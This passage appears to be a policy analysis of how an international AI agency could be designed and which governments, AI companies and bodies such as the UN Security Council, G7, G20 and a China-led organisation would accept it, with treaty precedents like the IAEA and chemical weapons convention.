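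A deal between very few states can be quicker still. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 to discuss a partial nuclear test ban. Their governments signed the treaty on 5 August. It needed only their three ratifications, so it took effect quickly, on 10 October. An AI agreement that took the same 87 days would be in force by the end of December 2027. But the three countries had been discussing a test ban for years, and the treaty did not create an agency or provide for inspections.

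Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause first and governments to negotiate an international agreement afterwards. That order makes sense on these timetables, since companies can pause without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve an agreement. The pause would also be fragile, because any company could resume work during the negotiations. Starting late would still be better than not starting, as the more capable systems would still need to be governed once they existed.

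### Choices that decide whether it works

The founding treaty should probably require ratification by the United States, China and any twenty or so other states before it takes effect. If it named neither country, an agency to cap training compute could be founded entirely by countries that train no large models. A certification agency could more easily start without the two powers, because its trade limits would give them a reason to join later, as the chemical weapons treaty's did for states outside it. The treaty could also name the countries that make AI chips and chipmaking machines, but each of them could then block it by not ratifying.

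Taiwan needs a separate solution, since it manufactures most of the world's advanced chips but could not join a treaty open only to UN members. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with that agency and the United States. China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for AI.

Voting rules matter most once the agency is operating. The IAEA's Board decides most questions by simple majority, so it could report Syria to the UN Security Council over Russian and Chinese objections. Scher and colleagues would require consensus in the Executive Council and give each member a veto over the technical staff. This would reassure the United States and China, but it would also let a government accused of cheating block the response.

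An AI agency will also have to change its technical limits often, and treaty amendments are far too slow for that. Changing the IAEA Statute takes a two-thirds vote and then ratification by two-thirds of all members, and an amendment of 1999 to enlarge the Board had still not taken effect a quarter of a century later. Other treaties offer quicker methods:

- Under the ozone protocol, parties can tighten the limits on chemicals they already control by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind everyone.
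- A revision of the ITU's radio regulations applies provisionally to states that signed it without objecting. If a government then says nothing for 36 months, the ITU treats it as having agreed.
- In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agency's head could change a compute threshold at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

The emergency rule fits AI best. Three years of silence would be longer than the useful life of many thresholds.

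Provisional application could also save time at the start. The annex to the IAEA Statute took effect on the day the treaty opened for signature, so a preparatory commission could set up the organisation while parliaments were still debating. The test ban treaty's preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations that has detected North Korea's nuclear tests, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. An AI agency could start its chip registry and incident desk on signature. Inspections would probably have to wait, particularly in the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting and the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999.

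Under the IAEA Statute, members pay for staff and most inspections through compulsory contributions, while gifts can help to pay for technical assistance. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote. An AI agency should separate compulsory and voluntary funding in the same way, because a company or government that paid for inspections voluntarily could threaten to stop. Scher and colleagues propose charging only the members of the Executive Council. Poorer countries could then join for free, but the whole budget would depend on the states under the closest inspection. The budget need not be large. The OPCW's is €80.5 million, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, less than half of what the IAEA plans to spend on verification.

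Each member would also have to pass a law that lets inspectors into private data centres. The chemical weapons treaty has done this for commercial plants. Companies declare certain chemicals and accept routine inspections, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous substances, according to NTI. In the United States, inspectors may need a search warrant if a company refuses. The treaty also lets a host protect secrets during a challenge inspection, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers. An AI treaty could not copy that provision, because inspectors would need to examine the computers. Scher and colleagues instead propose giving inspectors supervised access to a developer's code and data, and forbidding them to take any storage device away.

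Governments may be more willing to join if they know how they can leave. Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Four months is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre, so the remaining members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. The notice period is short for a treaty; the ITU, for example, requires a year. But a government could spend the four months collecting chips and data, and begin a forbidden training run on the day the notice expired.

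## What governments and AI companies would accept

Naming the United States and China in an agency's founding treaty would not make either want to join. Both made many statements about AI in 2026, but what they signed, funded or refused is a better guide to what they would accept. Actions are also a better guide than statements for AI companies, whose leaders asked for international rules that September and released new models within days.

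### The United States

On 20 February 2026 the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. According to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, he said that bureaucracy and central control would hold back the use of AI, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. He also warned that governments could use safety as an excuse for tyranny. Trump repeated the rejection before the General Assembly on 22 September.

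American domestic policy fits these statements. An executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, but it rules out compulsory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A September agreement with company heads also relies mainly on self-regulation. The US government is unlikely to let an international agency license American AI companies when it refuses to license them itself.

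But the administration accepts some government power over AI, and seems to object mainly to sharing it with other governments. In June, Trump ordered officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. In July, Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, criticised what he called an embargo on Anthropic's latest models.

The United States also cooperates with other countries when it can set the terms. It leads Pax Silica, a group that tries to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. The group's founding declaration is not binding. The group had 24 signatories after a summit in June, where the United States and 34 other countries also endorsed a pro-growth approach to AI.

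The clearest change came in talks with China. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and this preference probably also explains the strange wording of the American proposal on the ITU's Resolution 214. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought such working groups could stop problems from escalating.

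In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. President Biden had reached a narrower understanding with Xi in 2024 that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These deals suggest that the American government may make commitments to China that it would refuse to make to the UN. The two countries could build on the incident channel, for instance by telling each other about their largest training runs. They seem much further from agreeing to inspections. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, and if he believes that, he has little reason to accept limits on American companies.

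### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China presents itself as the UN's main supporter on AI. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 treats the UN as the main channel for international cooperation, and in February 2026 China voted for the members of the Scientific Panel. At the Security Council in September, Chinese ambassador Fu Cong warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for humanity. China also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

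The Chinese government already oversees Chinese AI companies. Since 2023, those offering chatbots to the public have had to carry out security assessments and register with the authorities. Admitting foreign inspectors would be a much bigger step, and there is little public sign that China would take it. Its support for the UN has required few concessions so far, because none of the UN's AI bodies can inspect a Chinese laboratory.

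China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It is based on a treaty and is not part of the UN, although its founding agreement commits it to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter. Its 38 founding members, about a fifth as many as the UN has, include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. By November, China had become the first country to ratify the agreement, so it had probably entered into force only recently, if at all.

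The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims give it no power to inspect developers or certify countries, so it is not an international AI agency on the model of the IAEA.

Whether the organisation competes with the UN depends on what it does next. Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Guterres attended the signing. If it trains officials and shares computing power, it will do work the UN has no money for. Tanner and colleagues, however, think China wants to build an alternative set of institutions. The organisation would become a rival if its members adopted its standards instead of the ITU's, or settled their positions in Shanghai before coming to the Global Dialogue. It would be a good sign if the organisation signed a formal agreement with the UN on who does what, as the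 IAEA did in 1957.

Countries can work with both China and the United States. Kazakhstan signed the agreement in Shanghai less than a month after joining Pax Silica. Doing both makes sense for a government that wants chips from one power and training from the other.

### Access first

Governments outside the two leading powers disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, but many of them worry that safety rules will shut them out. In *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected statements from the UN meetings in September:

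- Nigeria's vice-president said his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia".
- Pakistan took the calls for slower development seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".
- India defended each country's right to develop its own models in line with its national goals.
- The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the Global Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building. Like South Africa, it connected AI with its minerals.
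- Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.
- Argentina promised not to regulate AI in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents.

Pakistan's position is probably the most useful to anyone designing an agency. It leaves room for limits on the most powerful models, provided they do not protect whoever is already ahead. A cap on training compute would have trouble meeting that condition, because American and Chinese companies could keep using the models they had already trained, while an Indian company could not train its own. Certification would be easier to accept, especially if it came with money for regulators and a way for newcomers to get a licence.

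All of these countries except Türkiye belong to the Group of 77, but Argentina and Pakistan clearly want different things. Members that agree on capacity-building might still vote differently on an inspectorate. Some members could bargain with their minerals, though a country that withheld cobalt would lose export income.

The European Union has the strongest AI rules, and the European Commission has supported the call by Norway and Finland to explore an international institution. But the EU has postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, which showed companies that European governments will push back a deadline under pressure. The delay mainly affects uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable models already apply.

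The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree on a single set of global principles and standards. His government was not among the original signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call or the first governments to sign the Paris declaration in November. In 2025 the previous prime minister joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit. This record suggests that Britain would help write tests and standards but hesitate to join an agency that the United States opposed.

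### What the companies asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

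OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of these calls, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out. They may still have been sincere, since they had presumably trained the models earlier, and a developer can release one model while delaying a more dangerous one. But outsiders could not tell whether anything had slowed down.

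OpenAI went further in an announcement described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026). It said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It also proposed a series of capability thresholds. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and what a company would have to do to pass.

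A company that pauses alone can lose customers and researchers to its competitors, so it has a commercial reason to want rules that bind everyone. This motive makes companies' support for common limits more believable than an appeal to conscience would. For the same reason, they will probably object to rules their competitors can escape. Private agreements to slow down could violate competition law, which gives companies another reason to want governments involved.

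Altman told the Security Council on 23 September what he wanted from governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, lists his main requests:

- common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping humans in control
- evidence that countries can compare, so that they can verify compliance
- rapid reporting of incidents
- secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

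He added that the standards should not protect established companies and should work for open models as well as closed ones. He also said developers should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

This was less than Altman had asked for in 2023, when he and two colleagues proposed an international authority with inspectors. Two days before the briefing, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI argued that the United States should lead the work on international standards. It wanted CAISI to develop them with other countries, including standards for AI systems that improve themselves, according to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026). The US government would find this plan easier to accept than a new agency, but the Chinese government would have good reason to distrust standards that a US government body had drafted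 with American companies.

Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but that the problem was too big for one company. The scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, made the most demanding request. He called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Under licensing, a government could refuse a company permission to go ahead, which Altman's standards would not necessarily allow.

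Tony Oweke, the former UN negotiator, complained to Stokel-Walker that technology companies had urged governments to work together on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN's discussions. This has been less true of OpenAI and Anthropic since the briefing. The companies could address the rest of the complaint without a treaty, by giving the Scientific Panel access to their unpublished test results.

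### How the Security Council replied

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The table combines the Center's account with those of The News International and Xinhua.

| Council member | What its representative said | Likely view of an agency |
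|---|---|---|
| France | Countries should write common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards | In favour |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent | Open to standards, unclear on inspections |
| China | Countries should cooperate, and development matters as much as security | In favour of shared rules, unclear on inspections |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause, and dialogue must not turn into global governance | Opposed |
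| Russia | Humans must control AI, but each state should decide how | Opposed to outside control |
| Liberia | The Council should not wait for a collapse before it acts | In favour of early action, but wary of over-regulation |

The members were discussing AI in general and did not vote on an agency, so the last column is an inference. It shows that Altman could expect little from the Council. Russia and the United States both want national governments to keep control of AI, and each has a veto. France could still use the Council to draw attention to an incident or to ask the Scientific Panel for a briefing.

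Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the two leading AI powers as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. Three days later, the two powers announced an incident channel between themselves. Altman had asked for a similar channel for a wider group that included infrastructure operators and technical experts. A channel between two governments would not have warned Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal.

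### The smaller clubs

Governments that cannot get an agreement through the UN can try a smaller group. The main ones differ greatly in membership and legal force:

| Group | Members | Are the two leading powers in it? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | The United States only | None |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Usually both | None, only statements and voluntary promises |
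| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | The United States only | Political promises |
| OECD | 38 countries | The United States only | Its AI principles and reporting forms are voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | The Council's 46 members, and other countries that join | The United States signed in 2024, China has not | Binding on states that ratify it |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Political promises |

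The institutes are best placed to act first on testing because they employ people who can evaluate frontier models, and some already have access to them. CAISI's five agreements cover most of the leading American developers, and the British institute has tested their models too. The network has run joint tests to see whether its members get comparable results. The network could give the UN much of what Guterres asked for in Barbados, but its members have no shared right of entry, and a company can end a voluntary agreement. American participation may also weaken, because Trump's June order put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of early access to models and gave the standards institute that houses CAISI only a consultative role.

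The summits have brought the United States and China together, most notably at Bletchley in 2023, when both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Since then, the summits' hosts have paid more attention to investment and practical uses. Kratsios welcomed the change of name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" in New Delhi. The next large summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the second Global Dialogue in New York. The Swiss hosts could ask companies to adopt whatever governments have agreed at the Dialogue, but they will have little to build on if it fails.

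The G7 has a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima Process, and the OECD publishes companies' reports on how they follow it. The reports make some safety practices easier to compare, although the companies write them themselves. G7 officials updated the reporting system in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted in Évian, France, a month later. AI executives attended the leaders' working lunch there, so a lack of access to the companies does not explain the omission.

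The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty in the table, and it deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and states may exempt activities that protect their national security. A state could comply with it while a company on its territory trained a dangerous model. But the convention could help people harmed by decisions that public authorities make with AI.

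The G20 may be the most interesting group for the coming year because it includes the United States, China, India and the EU. Burnham would need all of them to agree on his global standards, so the text will probably be weak. Even a short list of incidents that every G20 government promised to report would achieve more than the channel between Washington and Beijing.

### Acting without the two leading powers

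One argument against going ahead without the United States and China is that they have most of the world's large-scale AI computing power. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the Scientific Panel's July report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 percent, and all other countries share about 10 percent. Even if all the other countries signed and fully obeyed a strict compute cap, about 90 percent of this computing power would be unaffected.

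By the same figures, an agreement covering only the United States would reach three-quarters of the computing power, although China would then have time to catch up. An agreement covering every country except the United States would reach only a quarter, so China's support for the UN cannot make up for American opposition. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker, saying that only a few companies and their home governments can slow AI down.

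The opposing argument is that companies need customers as well as computers, and a country can require a safety test before anyone sells a model there, wherever the company trained it. If enough rich countries require the same test, companies will often find it cheaper to test every model than to make a separate version for each market. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect, because EU rules on privacy and chemicals have spread this way.

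AI companies have already responded to such pressure. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, added privacy notices and controls, and restored access within about a month. Several American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta withheld some new models from Europe in 2024 because of uncertainty over the rules, and refused to sign the code in 2025.

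A made-up example shows how far this pressure could go. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, and a coalition of countries accounts for a fifth of that, or $10 billion:

- Independent tests cost the developer $200 million a year. It pays, because leaving would cost far more in lost sales.
- The coalition can also fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, as the EU can under the AI Act. That is $1.5 billion, enough to make cheating on the tests a bad bet.
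- The coalition then tells the developer to stop training its next model for six months. If the developer expects the delay to lose it a large part of the other $40 billion to a competitor, it may prefer to leave.

Market rules can therefore get companies to test their models, report incidents and disclose how they train them. The rules are much less effective at stopping development, and they would be hard to apply to a model that a company never sells. They also cannot stop people from downloading an open model from a country outside the coalition.

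The coalition would also have to withstand American pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American companies. A European government that depends on American chips, cloud services and military protection might give in sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic would. A large coalition would be harder to punish, but countries such as Nigeria and India would want something in return for joining, and the Europeans have little computing power to offer.

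The coalition's strongest leverage would come from controlling the supply of chips, rather than access to its customers. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control key steps in making AI chips, so together they could slow frontier development in both the United States and China, which no market rule could do. But the Netherlands and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, Taiwan has endorsed its principles, and all three rely on the United States for their security. They are therefore far more likely to help the United States enforce an agreement with China than to force the United States into one.
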